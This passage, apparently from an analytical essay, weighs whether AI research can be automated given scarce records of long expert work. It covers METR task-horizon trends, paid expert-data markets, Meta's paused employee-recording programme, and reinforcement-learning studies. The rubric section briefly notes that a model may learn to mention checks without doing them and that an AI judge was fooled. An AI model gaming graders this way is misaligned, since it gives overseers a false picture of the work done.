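To give that token half of all the attention, $g$ must be about 6.9 with 1,000 tokens and 13.8 with a million, so the lead only doubles when the text is a thousand times as long. Models did worse on long inputs in 2025, and by the author's account GPT-4.1 fell to 60% on simple recall at 128,000 tokens, but this arithmetic doesn't imply that this decline is unavoidable.

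The author also compared today's training to teaching a model English from three-word phrases. That model would never learn to follow a paragraph, and by the same reasoning, a model trained on texts of a few thousand tokens shouldn't be expected to handle a million. The comparison understates what the longer texts offer, because a few thousand tokens can contain arguments, plans and corrections, unlike a three-word phrase. They lack narrower things, such as examples of someone revisiting a decision made weeks earlier for reasons that no longer apply.

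The author makes a better point about the order of events. The author imagined two datasets, one of finished papers and another that paired each paper with the earlier work it drew on. Only the second would show how one experiment suggests the next. The author had no experimental evidence for this, but Gong and colleagues' comparison of code histories with papers later gave it some support.

The remaining reason was an analogy with robotics, where the number of possible situations grows so fast that no dataset covers them. A million tokens likewise form about 500 billion pairs, but a language model handles every pair with the same weights, so it doesn't have to learn a separate rule for each. The same sharing of rules is why Foster, Block and Misra's bound doesn't depend on length.

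The author doubted that AI-generated records could fill the gap, because models couldn't yet produce long work good enough to train on. This objection weakens as models improve. If a model occasionally completes a ten-hour task and a program can check the result, each success provides a record of ten-hour work that no person had to produce.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has tracked the length of the tasks they can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is how long skilled people take over tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays people to attempt each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that can be written as

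$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The LessWrong post gave a leading model's horizon in 2025 as about an hour, with 80% success at 15 minutes and 99% at less than a minute. Those figures match a $\beta$ of 1.

Horizons then grew quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In January, Cotra had predicted 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March that looked much too low. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

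In November METR published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

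These results are evidence against the claim that models need records of work as long as the projects they will do. Horizons rose from one hour to 12 in about a year, while public records of long projects remained rare. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and linked the faster growth to spending on reinforcement learning. It predicted that growth would slow again once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. The evidence isn't conclusive, because AI companies may have trained on private recordings, and 12 hours is still much shorter than six months.

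Going from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon to 1,000 hours would take a little over six doublings. At four months per doubling, the rate Newsroom America reports, models would reach 1,000 hours in spring 2028. But the doublings may not all be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AI barely changes between two-minute tasks and 30-minute ones, then rises steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so a forecast that relies on the early jump would be too optimistic.

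The figures are also uncertain. In January METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which is still not many, and Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. In March METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The growth rate is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The check could not rule out that METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would bias the results.

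### Length on a test and length at work

A model with a 12-hour horizon may still be unable to do some of the work a researcher does in 12 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people it times are skilled but new to the task, like a freelancer or a recent hire. An employee who knows the project would often be faster. The tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and mostly involve software. Models do worse when a task is messier, or when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

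METR's idea of a long task is close to Kosoy's notion of coherence time. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

Even on these tasks, accumulated slips don't seem to be the main reason for failure. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random mistakes were building up, as in the example with 1,000 steps, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of these tasks. The tasks it always failed probably required something it couldn't do even in a short task.

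AI companies' own work shows a similar pattern. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model. Task length may explain some of that gap, but the kind of work clearly matters a great deal. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said the company's automated "research intern" could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

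In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that such internal data shows that METR's chart is badly misleading. For 1 September, Naam compares an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours with internal figures from OpenAI and Google of about 12 and 9 minutes, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from ECI, a general index of AI capability; METR did not measure it. An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, an objection that Naam addresses in an addendum. If a fifth of a company's requests rely on information that the agent never receives, the agent can't reach 80% at any task length.

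In the internal figures, the success rate is 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at around three hours, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.6 in METR's formula. At that value, making a task ten times as long would divide the odds of success by about four, whereas at a $\beta$ of 1 it would divide them by ten. This calculation is rough because the two figures may not describe the same models or the same month. It suggests that AI often fails at real research tasks for reasons other than length. This fits the Remote Labor Index, where longer freelance projects were no harder for AI than shorter ones.

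### Building long projects out of short skills

People manage a six-month project by writing plans, looking things up and asking colleagues about earlier work, rather than by keeping it all in their heads. A project can even continue after everyone who started it has left. A model might manage a long project the same way if it can do the short tasks, keep useful notes and notice when something has gone wrong.

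In a long project, noticing mistakes matters most. Suppose a project consists of 1,000 one-hour steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. If any uncorrected mistake ruins the project, the model succeeds 0.004% of the time. If it catches and repairs 90% of its mistakes, it succeeds 37% of the time, and if it catches and repairs 99%, it succeeds 90% of the time. A model with modest skill at each step can therefore complete a long project if it is very good at checking its work.

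Checking work is a short task when a test fails within minutes. It takes longer when the signs are spread over weeks and no single hour of work looks wrong. For example, a team may slowly realise that all its recent gains came from test questions that had leaked into the training data.

The LessWrong post accepted that people have a small working memory, and that looking up and summarising old material could in theory be enough for AI. It objected that existing systems did this by crude rules, such as summarising the oldest text first, and would need long workflows to learn better ones. A developer could get around part of this problem by shrinking the memory instead of lengthening the project. A model that sees only 10,000 tokens at a time must take notes during an afternoon of debugging, much as a model with a larger memory would over several months. But the model might not learn to use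 notes on ideas that are new to it, the case Byrnes raised with the linear algebra textbook.

The imaginary company has many more examples of short skills than of whole projects. Gong and colleagues found a median of 15 recorded decisions per project, so 2,000 projects would contain about 30,000 decisions about which experiment to run or which component to replace. Each project also contains hundreds of occasions for writing a note or checking a result.

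Some decisions come up only once or twice in a project, such as whether to start it and when to give it up. The company has about 2,000 examples of each, and it learns whether a decision was right only months later, if at all. Trial and error is little help with these decisions. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success takes a long time to confirm, and gives the example of choosing a new research direction. Kosoy was right to count projects rather than hours for these decisions.

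## Paying for and recording expert work

By June 2026, AI companies were paying Mercor roughly $1.8 billion a year for experts' work and judgement. If companies can pay people to create scarce records within months, Kosoy's fourth premise matters much less. The trade in expert work shows that they can do this in law and banking. It is harder in AI research, because few of the people worth recording are for hire and their employers want to keep the work secret.

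### From crowd workers to professionals

Companies used to buy most of their human-made training data from crowd workers, who might label photographs or pick the better of two chatbot replies. Forethought describes how Scale AI and similar firms have since moved to credentialed professionals. By October 2026, experts made up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for online data work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting. Recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour for a civil rights lawyer, $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer.

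Paying experts to record their work can quickly fill a gap in training data, as an example from banking shows. El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload*, reported that OpenAI had more than 100 former investment bankers working on a secret project called Mercury. They earned $150 an hour for writing prompts and building financial models. The Decoder's *Bloomberg* adds that outside vendors recruited the participants, who each built a model every week. At that pace, 100 people would produce 1,000 examples in ten weeks. If each example took ten hours, the set would cost $1.5 million. Forethought uses step-by-step records of how someone built a financial model as an example of a gap in coverage, because they are hard to find even though finished models are fairly easy to find.

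Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% came from companies that develop general-purpose models. The Information reported these figures from a financial document, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relayed them in Chinese. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly $410 million in those six months. If they earned $100 an hour on average, that paid for about 4 million hours of expert work, twice as many as the imaginary company got by recording 1,000 researchers for a year. Some of those hours went into testing models rather than training them.

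Investors expect the trade in expert work to grow. In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), by its chief executive, Foody. Foody puts the number of experts in Mercor's network at more than five million, and argues that demand for specialised knowledge will keep growing as models improve. Foody has a commercial interest in that forecast, because Mercor sells this knowledge. China's six biggest AI developers also buy in this market, and together spend about $500 million a year on American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

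The best-documented purchases are of legal, medical, financial and ordinary software work. There is much less public evidence of companies buying records of AI research. Advertised rates don't suggest strong demand for the skills closest to AI research either, since a software engineer gets less than a third of what a lawyer can get. That gap may only reflect what lawyers charge their clients. AI companies also have less need to hire engineers through an agency, since they already employ thousands, and researchers at rival companies can't legally sell recordings of their employers' experiments.

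### What each kind of data teaches about research

Suppose a researcher finds one morning that the error of a large training run jumped overnight. A company that wants a model to handle this well could ask the researcher for a worked solution, a marking scheme, a practice environment or a screen recording.

A worked solution is a written account of the diagnosis. The researcher explains that a damaged data file would cause a jump at one particular point, so it makes sense to check the data first and restart the run from just before the jump. A model can imitate this account directly, and it includes the reasons for each step, which a code history usually lacks. However, the researcher writes it after finding the cause and will be tempted to leave out the two hours spent on a wrong idea. Medawar's complaint about papers applies here too, although a company paying for the account can require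 the researcher to include the wrong idea.

A marking scheme, or rubric, lists what a good answer should contain. It might give two points for checking whether the jump happens again on the same data, give two for changing only one thing at a time, and deduct three for blaming the learning rate without evidence. A second model can then use the rubric to grade thousands of attempts without taking more of the expert's time. Rubrics suit habits that researchers can state, such as comparing a new method with a properly tuned baseline. They work less well for tacit knowledge, because experts can't write criteria for qualities they can't describe. A model may also learn to mention the right checks without doing them, much as a convincing picture of a bathroom fooled the AI judge of freelance work.

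An environment is a working copy of software in which a model can practise, usually with an automatic check of the result. Forethought cites Mechanize, a start-up that builds difficult environments out of real software systems. Deeptune, which Mercor bought in July, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for the same purpose, according to Foody. For the failed training run, an engineer could plant a fault in a small copy of the code and let a model try repairs until the error falls to its proper level. The environment doesn't need a demonstration, so one engineer can create practice for a skill that few people have. This would teach the model to repair the run, but judging whether the run was worth starting may be more valuable, and it is hard to build a check for that judgement.

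A screen recording shows what the researcher did in the order it happened, including which graph they opened first and which idea they dropped. It can include steps that nobody would think to mention, like the length of the laser builders' wire. But it doesn't include the researcher's reasons, and much of it is irrelevant. If the researcher stares at a graph for five minutes and then stops the run, the recording shows five minutes of an unchanging graph. A recording is the only one of these products that can cover a six-month project without taking much of the researcher's time, so it matters most for the long projects that Kosoy worried about.

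Screen recordings and researchers' explanations are more useful together than separately. A company could record a researcher's screen for a week, then ask them to explain briefly the three or four decisions that mattered, while they still remember which approaches failed.

### What 300 years of experience would cost

Forethought calculates that 1,000 people in a given job could give an AI 300 years' worth of experience within four months by recording their screens and wearing head cameras. Four months of work by 1,000 people is 333 years, or about 667,000 hours at 2,000 working hours a year.

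The table shows the cost of that time. The first three rows use the highest rates that PYMNTS lists. The fourth uses the median pay of Meta employees, which is $388,200 a year according to The News International's *Zuckerberg leaked audio shows Meta used employees to train AI*. The last two rows use assumed figures for what AI researchers cost their employers.

| People recorded | Cost per hour | Cost of 333 years |
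|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | $120 | $80 million |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | $113 million |
| Lawyers | $400 | $267 million |
| Meta employees at median pay | $194 | $129 million |
| AI researchers at $1 million a year | $500 | $333 million |
| AI researchers at $5 million a year | $2,500 | $1.7 billion |

Large AI companies can afford all of these. Meta alone expected to spend at least $125 billion on capital projects in 2026 (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash*), and the most expensive row is 1.3% of that.

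The table also overstates the cost of recording a company's own researchers, because the company pays their salaries anyway. The extra cost is mainly software, storage and any time they spend explaining themselves. If about 1,000 researchers who each cost $1 million a year spent half an hour of each eight-hour day on explanations, four months of this would cost about $21 million. The 10 companies that Zeki counted have an average of about 2,100 researchers and engineers, so a company of that size would need to record about half of them.

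If each of the 1,000 people makes one real decision a week about what to try next, they would make about 17,000 decisions in four months. That is more than the 13,271 in ResearchTrails, which Gong and colleagues had to reconstruct from public code. The 1,000 researchers could also explain their decisions.

It is less clear that 333 years of experience would be enough. Forethought's calculation applies to a later stage, when automated researchers have already made AI learn as efficiently as people do. A company that is still trying to automate AI research has to use today's training methods. At 2,000 words a day per person, the recordings would contain about 170 million words of code, notes and messages, which may be enough for fine-tuning but probably not for teaching a model the skill from scratch.

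The company also can't pay to speed up recording, because a new kind of record of a six-month project takes six months to collect. Each person would work for about 667 hours in four months, so the recordings wouldn't contain a 1,000-hour project from beginning to end. Recording 10,000 people would produce ten times as much experience but still no complete project. The company could reconstruct the earlier months from its code and messages, as Gong and colleagues did, but it couldn't recover anything that left no trace at the time.

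### Meta records its own staff

Meta tried the cheap method of recording people while they do their normal work. In April 2026 it began installing software on its US employees' computers to log mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take some screenshots in selected applications and websites (Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). Meta called the programme the Model Capability Initiative.

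Meta's stated reason fits poorly with Kosoy's argument. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta told staff AI models were already very good at research and at technical skills like coding, but still had trouble with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Hundreds of millions of people use dropdown menus every day, but they rarely leave a record that anyone can train on, so Meta was short of data on an ordinary skill.

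At a staff meeting on 30 April, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a reason much closer to Kosoy's. In a leaked recording, he said that AI learns from "watching really smart people do things". eWeek's *Leaked Audio Reveals Why Meta Tracked Employees Before Layoffs* reports that he considered Meta's engineers better subjects than outside contractors, and that the software also recorded VSCode, the program in which most engineers write code. Contractors could have shown how to use dropdown menus just as well, so Meta may have wanted the engineers' judgement too.

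Meta's staff objected to the programme from the start. When one employee asked how to opt out, Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology officer, replied that this wasn't possible on a company laptop, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Meta didn't run the programme in Europe because of privacy law and worker protections. heise online's *After protests* reports that some employees kept ignoring the consent request and others found ways to switch the software off. Employees worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some feared that they were training their replacements. Meta was about to lay off roughly 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. A petition against the programme gathered more than 1,500 signatures, according to the BBC.

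On 2 June Meta made two small concessions to employees, who could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for an exemption, Paul (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*. According to Tolomia, exemptions were for people who regularly handled sensitive information, remote workers with slow internet connections, and people who couldn't keep a laptop plugged in.

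Three weeks later, a Meta engineer discovered that the data was accessible across the company. TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026) reported that it included private conversations, transcriptions and information about people's performance. Meta said it had no sign that any employee had looked at the data improperly. It still paused the programme on 22 June, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). In mid-September the programme was still suspended, and the petition had passed 1,800 signatures. Meta said taking part would be optional if the programme came back. It hasn't said whether it trained any models on the data, according to Business Standard.

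The recording lasted about nine weeks. If it covered 10,000 people for 40 hours a week, Meta would have gathered 3.6 million hours, more than five times as much as in Forethought's example. The true figure could be well below or above that, but Meta evidently collected a huge quantity quickly once the software was in place. The programme stopped because Meta had failed to restrict access to the recordings.

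Asking for volunteers would be slower, though perhaps not by much. If a fifth of the researchers and engineers at an average-sized AI company agreed, about 420 people would need nine and a half months to record 333 years of work. A more serious problem is that volunteers may differ from everyone else. Senior researchers with the most valuable ideas are in a good position to refuse because they can easily find another job. People who know that the software is running may also save their frankest remarks for conversations it can't record.

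Contractors who sell training data have less power to refuse being recorded, but the practice has drawn similar objections. In October 2026 Noyb, a European digital rights group, filed complaints against Scale AI over how its training platform, Outlier, tracks its 900,000 workers, according to Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026). Meta owns 49% of Scale AI. These are accusations, and the outcome may depend on exactly what the workers agreed to. If Noyb wins, companies could still record contractors outside Europe, but they might have to change what they collect from European experts or do without their data.

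### Whose records they are

Foody distinguishes knowing how a task gets done from knowing how a particular company does it. A freelance bookkeeper can demonstrate double entry for Mercor, but to learn how a particular building firm decides which invoices to question, an AI company needs that firm's files and its staff's cooperation. Many firms will refuse, because their competitors could end up using an AI trained on their data. Forethought notes that a common way to sell AI to businesses is to promise never to train on their data. It expects firms to allow training eventually if the AI company pays enough or trains a separate model that only the firm can use.

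AI companies don't need such a deal to study AI research, because they own the code, the results and the laptops. This gives them better access to records of research than of most ordinary jobs. Forethought points out that they can also watch their AI fail at the actual job and then build examples or environments to correct it.

They may also collect more of these records every month without installing anything. A researcher who used to write code by hand now often tells an AI agent what to try. The researcher has to explain at least roughly what the experiment is for, and the company can keep those instructions. When the agent proposes a poor experiment and the researcher overrules it, the company gets a correction for the exact situation where the model went wrong. DAgger needs extra expert time for such corrections, but here researchers make them during their normal work. Bosworth described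 a future at Meta in which agents do most of the work while employees direct and review it. Research done that way would leave much better records of judgement than the code histories in ResearchTrails.

Secrecy limits what a company can do with such records, especially whom it can ask for help. Mercor works for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so a lab that asked Mercor's contractors to write problems about an unpublished training method would be trusting a supplier it shares with its main rivals. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security incident in March and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子. In the leaked recording, Zuckerberg told staff that Meta had not explained its own programme at first because it didn't want competitors to find out, according to Telecomlive's *In ‘leaked’ audio from Meta townhall, CEO Mark Zuckerberg tells employees*.

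Removing the secrets doesn't solve this. According to Roytburg, OpenAI was reportedly asking contractors in January 2026 to upload real spreadsheets and presentations from previous jobs, after deleting anything confidential. A spreadsheet can still be instructive without the client's name, but a plan for a training run would lose the model's size, the data mixture and the reasons for choosing them, which is most of what another researcher would want to know. Companies therefore have to do much of this work in-house. Even there, recording everyone's screen puts all their unpublished methods in one place, where a mistake like Meta's would expose them.

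The amount of researchers' time required depends on how many explained examples a model needs. At an hour each, 1,000 examples would take half of one person's working year. 100,000 examples would take 50 leading researchers a full year of doing nothing else, and no company would agree to that while its rivals carried on with their research. A company could ask less experienced researchers instead, but their demonstrations would be worse, and the experiment with two demonstrators of the same 107 tasks suggests that worse demonstrations can do more harm than good.

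Paying experts adds the least data on the rarest decisions, such as how to plan the largest training runs. Suppose that 50 people in the world have each led the training of a leading model three times. That makes 150 examples spread over several rival companies, and some of the older examples involve methods that nobody uses any more. A company could pay those people enough to change employers and learn what they remember, but hiring them would not add to the 150 examples that exist.

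## Learning research skill without demonstrations

When there are too few examples of a skill for a model to imitate, a company can try letting the model practise on problems with checkable answers, training it on records that other models have written, or using existing records of scientific decisions and results. Kosoy's fifth premise is that nothing replaces researchers' records quickly, so the argument holds only if all of these methods are slow or fail.

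### One step of trial and error

The best-known example of learning by practice is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company started from a base model that had learned to predict text and gave it no worked solutions to copy.

Each training step used 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked whether the final answer was correct or whether the code passed its tests. As in the ResearchTrails experiment, training then compared each answer's reward with the average for the group, but it also divided the difference by the standard deviation. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, its advantage is

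$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. (DeepSeek also rewarded answers for having the right format.) If 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely, while limiting how much the model can change at once.

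The reward doesn't show which part of an answer was good. If a correct answer includes a pointless step, training reinforces that step too. Over many attempts, though, useful steps appear in correct answers more often than pointless ones.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives, although nobody had shown it how. DeepSeek had left out demonstrations because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit the model.

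People still supplied the questions, the correct answers and the base model's training text, which contained plenty of mathematics. R1-Zero's output mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek first trained its next model, R1, on thousands of demonstrations of readable reasoning.

The method fails when the model never succeeds. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this happens on the very problems where the model most needs to learn something new. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is

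$$1 - (1-p)^{16}$$

That is 28% when $p$ is 2%, 15% when it is 1%, and 1.6% when it is 0.1%. This may be why the models that already succeeded at least 2% of the time all went on to learn in the earlier experiment on physical mechanisms.

### New skills or more reliable old ones

Trial and error can only reinforce what a model already does occasionally, so some researchers doubt that it adds new skills. They test this by comparing the base model with the trained model on pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the base model catches up when $k$ is large, training has mostly made existing solutions more reliable.

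*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reported that the lines of reasoning used by models trained with reinforcement learning were already among those the base models could produce, and that the range of problems the models could solve often narrowed during training. Six popular reinforcement learning algorithms performed similarly. Imitating a stronger model's solutions, however, did add new kinds of reasoning. If this is generally true, a company still needs demonstrations of any skill its model completely lacks.

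Very small changes can account for much of the improvement. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter model whose score on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with reinforcement learning. They had the untrained model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way raised the score to 18.4%, about nine tenths of the full gain. The trained model usually began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the untrained model to begin with that word recovered 35% of the gain by itself. Because the word carries little mathematical information, the untrained model must have had some of the ability already.

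Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, defend the opposite view. They trained models on single operations in invented systems of algebra, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, it gets a chain of $M$ steps right with probability about $p^M$. Raising $p$ from 0.3 to 0.7 therefore raises the success rate on five-step chains from 0.24% to 17%. The researchers count this as a new capability because the original model would almost never complete the chain.

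Part of this dispute is about what counts as a new skill. A model with a 0.24% success rate has about a 46% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts, so by pass@256 the skill might not count as new. But a company automating research gains little from a model that finishes a project once in a thousand tries.

Multiplying the success rates of single steps assumes that a model with all the separate skills can combine them, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had practised two mathematical skills separately did well on each but usually failed on problems that needed both. Their accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could extend a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if the model had first seen examples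 of two-part problems. Without those examples, even a model with all the separate skills didn't improve.

Other experiments were more encouraging. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models trained on a game of combining given numbers to reach a target could handle more numbers than they had practised on, and unfamiliar arrangements of the sums. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model that practised on problems joined in pairs scored 69.4% on problems joined in threes, compared with 40.3% after ordinary practice. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but practising individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. A company that wants an automated researcher should therefore probably have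 it practise whole small projects, from idea to result, as well as coding and statistics exercises.

A few demonstrations may be enough for a model to start learning a skill it lacks. Cai and colleagues first gave their models 256 attempts at each training problem. They then picked 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what each model could solve, trained the model to imitate a teacher's solutions, and returned to reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the models solved 9.8 percentage points more of the test problems within 256 attempts than the base models did. Ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered the share solved by 0.5 points.

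The experiment used only about 60 demonstrations, in three rounds of 20. If research skills work the same way, Kosoy's specialised dataset might need dozens of examples per skill, which even a small team could write. But the teacher in this experiment could explain how to solve the problems, while experts often can't explain research taste.

### Open problems in mathematics

Research mathematics is a good test of the fifth premise. There are few competent research mathematicians, and their papers leave out most failed attempts. If this shortage of records were decisive, AI should have struggled with research mathematics for a long time.

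On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

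These results show that AI can do expert-level work in a field with few experts and few process records, but not that it can do so without demonstrations. OpenAI hasn't released its model, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. The model may have learned mostly by practice, or it may also have imitated thousands of solutions that mathematicians wrote for pay. The market for expert work was large enough by 2026 for paid solutions to be a realistic source. If the model did learn from them, companies would have gathered the necessary records within a few years, so the shortage would have been temporary.

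Mathematics is also unusually well suited to trial and error. A program such as Lean can check a proof line by line, and about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code for this, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew had a sign error, which is the kind of mistake a proof checker catches. A model also learns more from reading a finished proof than from reading a machine-learning paper. The proof contains all the reasoning needed to establish its result, even if it doesn't show how the author found it, whereas the paper leaves out the reasons for running one experiment rather than another.

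People had already chosen the problems as worth solving. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. An automated AI researcher would often have to choose its own problems, and a proof checker can't grade that choice.

### Models that write the missing records

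One reply to Kosoy proposed using a model to write out researchers' unwritten thoughts, which would avoid having to record anybody. People write down little of their slow, deliberate thinking, so a model trained on the web has to guess how they reached their conclusions. Once a model is roughly as capable as a person, it could write out that thinking in full, summarise it and remove the nonsense, and the next model could train on the result.

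This is a form of amplification: getting better work from a model by giving it more time, copies or structure, then training on that work. For example, 50 copies might spend a day criticising a plan for an experiment, and training could then teach a single copy to produce a plan of that quality in a minute. The reply added that writing training data is also a job. If imitators of average people can automate many jobs, this could be one of the first.

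Kosoy had two doubts. The first was about realizability. A learner might be able to represent one human mind, but a large team of simulated minds working for a long time is more complicated, and the learner may be unable to compress the team's work. A bigger learner might manage it, but Kosoy thought this would be no better than running the original imitation faster. The second was that a person's stream of thought mixes steps that advance the goal with accidents of wording. An imitator has to learn both, which may be much harder than achieving the goal.

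Rewarding correct answers partly solves the second problem, because wording that doesn't affect the answer earns no extra reward on average. But *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that these rewards alone don't ensure that the written reasoning affects the answer, or that a reader could work out the answer from it. So a model's account of how it solved a problem may be a poor guide for the next model.

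The compression step that Kosoy doubted has worked in mathematics. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had a model generate many solutions, discarded the bad ones, and kept about 600,000 samples of reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model that learned from DeepSeek's larger model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, while a model of the same size that learned by its own trial and error scored 47.0%. The first model had absorbed much of what the larger one had found through millions of attempts. But a solution to a competition problem is far simpler than the work of a thousand simulated researchers, so Kosoy's doubt may still apply to long projects.

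Discarding bad samples is easy in mathematics because a wrong method rarely produces the right answer. Suppose a model reasons soundly in a fraction $s$ of cases and otherwise has a chance $g$ of guessing correctly. If a company keeps only the samples with correct answers, the sound share of what it keeps is

$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,g}$$

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so $g$ is about 0.001 for a blind guess. If the model reasons soundly only 10% of the time, 99% of the samples with correct answers are sound. But if the question is which of two research ideas will work better, $g$ is 0.5 and only 18% of the samples with correct answers are sound, while the rest are bad arguments that reached the right answer by chance.

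In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tried to train OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to predict which of two AI research ideas would perform better. They had the model write out its reasoning, kept the samples that reached the correct answer, and trained it on those. Its accuracy fell slightly, from 51.4% to 48.0%. They suspect that much of the reasoning in those samples was unsound.

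Training a model to imitate model-written records can also fail when the records are decent. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a model write research plans from published papers. These plans met 24.1% of the grading criteria, twice as many as plans by the 4-billion-parameter model the researchers hoped to improve. After that model learned to imitate these plans, its own met only 3.4%. It had picked up their style, down to the same first word, but started to ignore explicit requirements.

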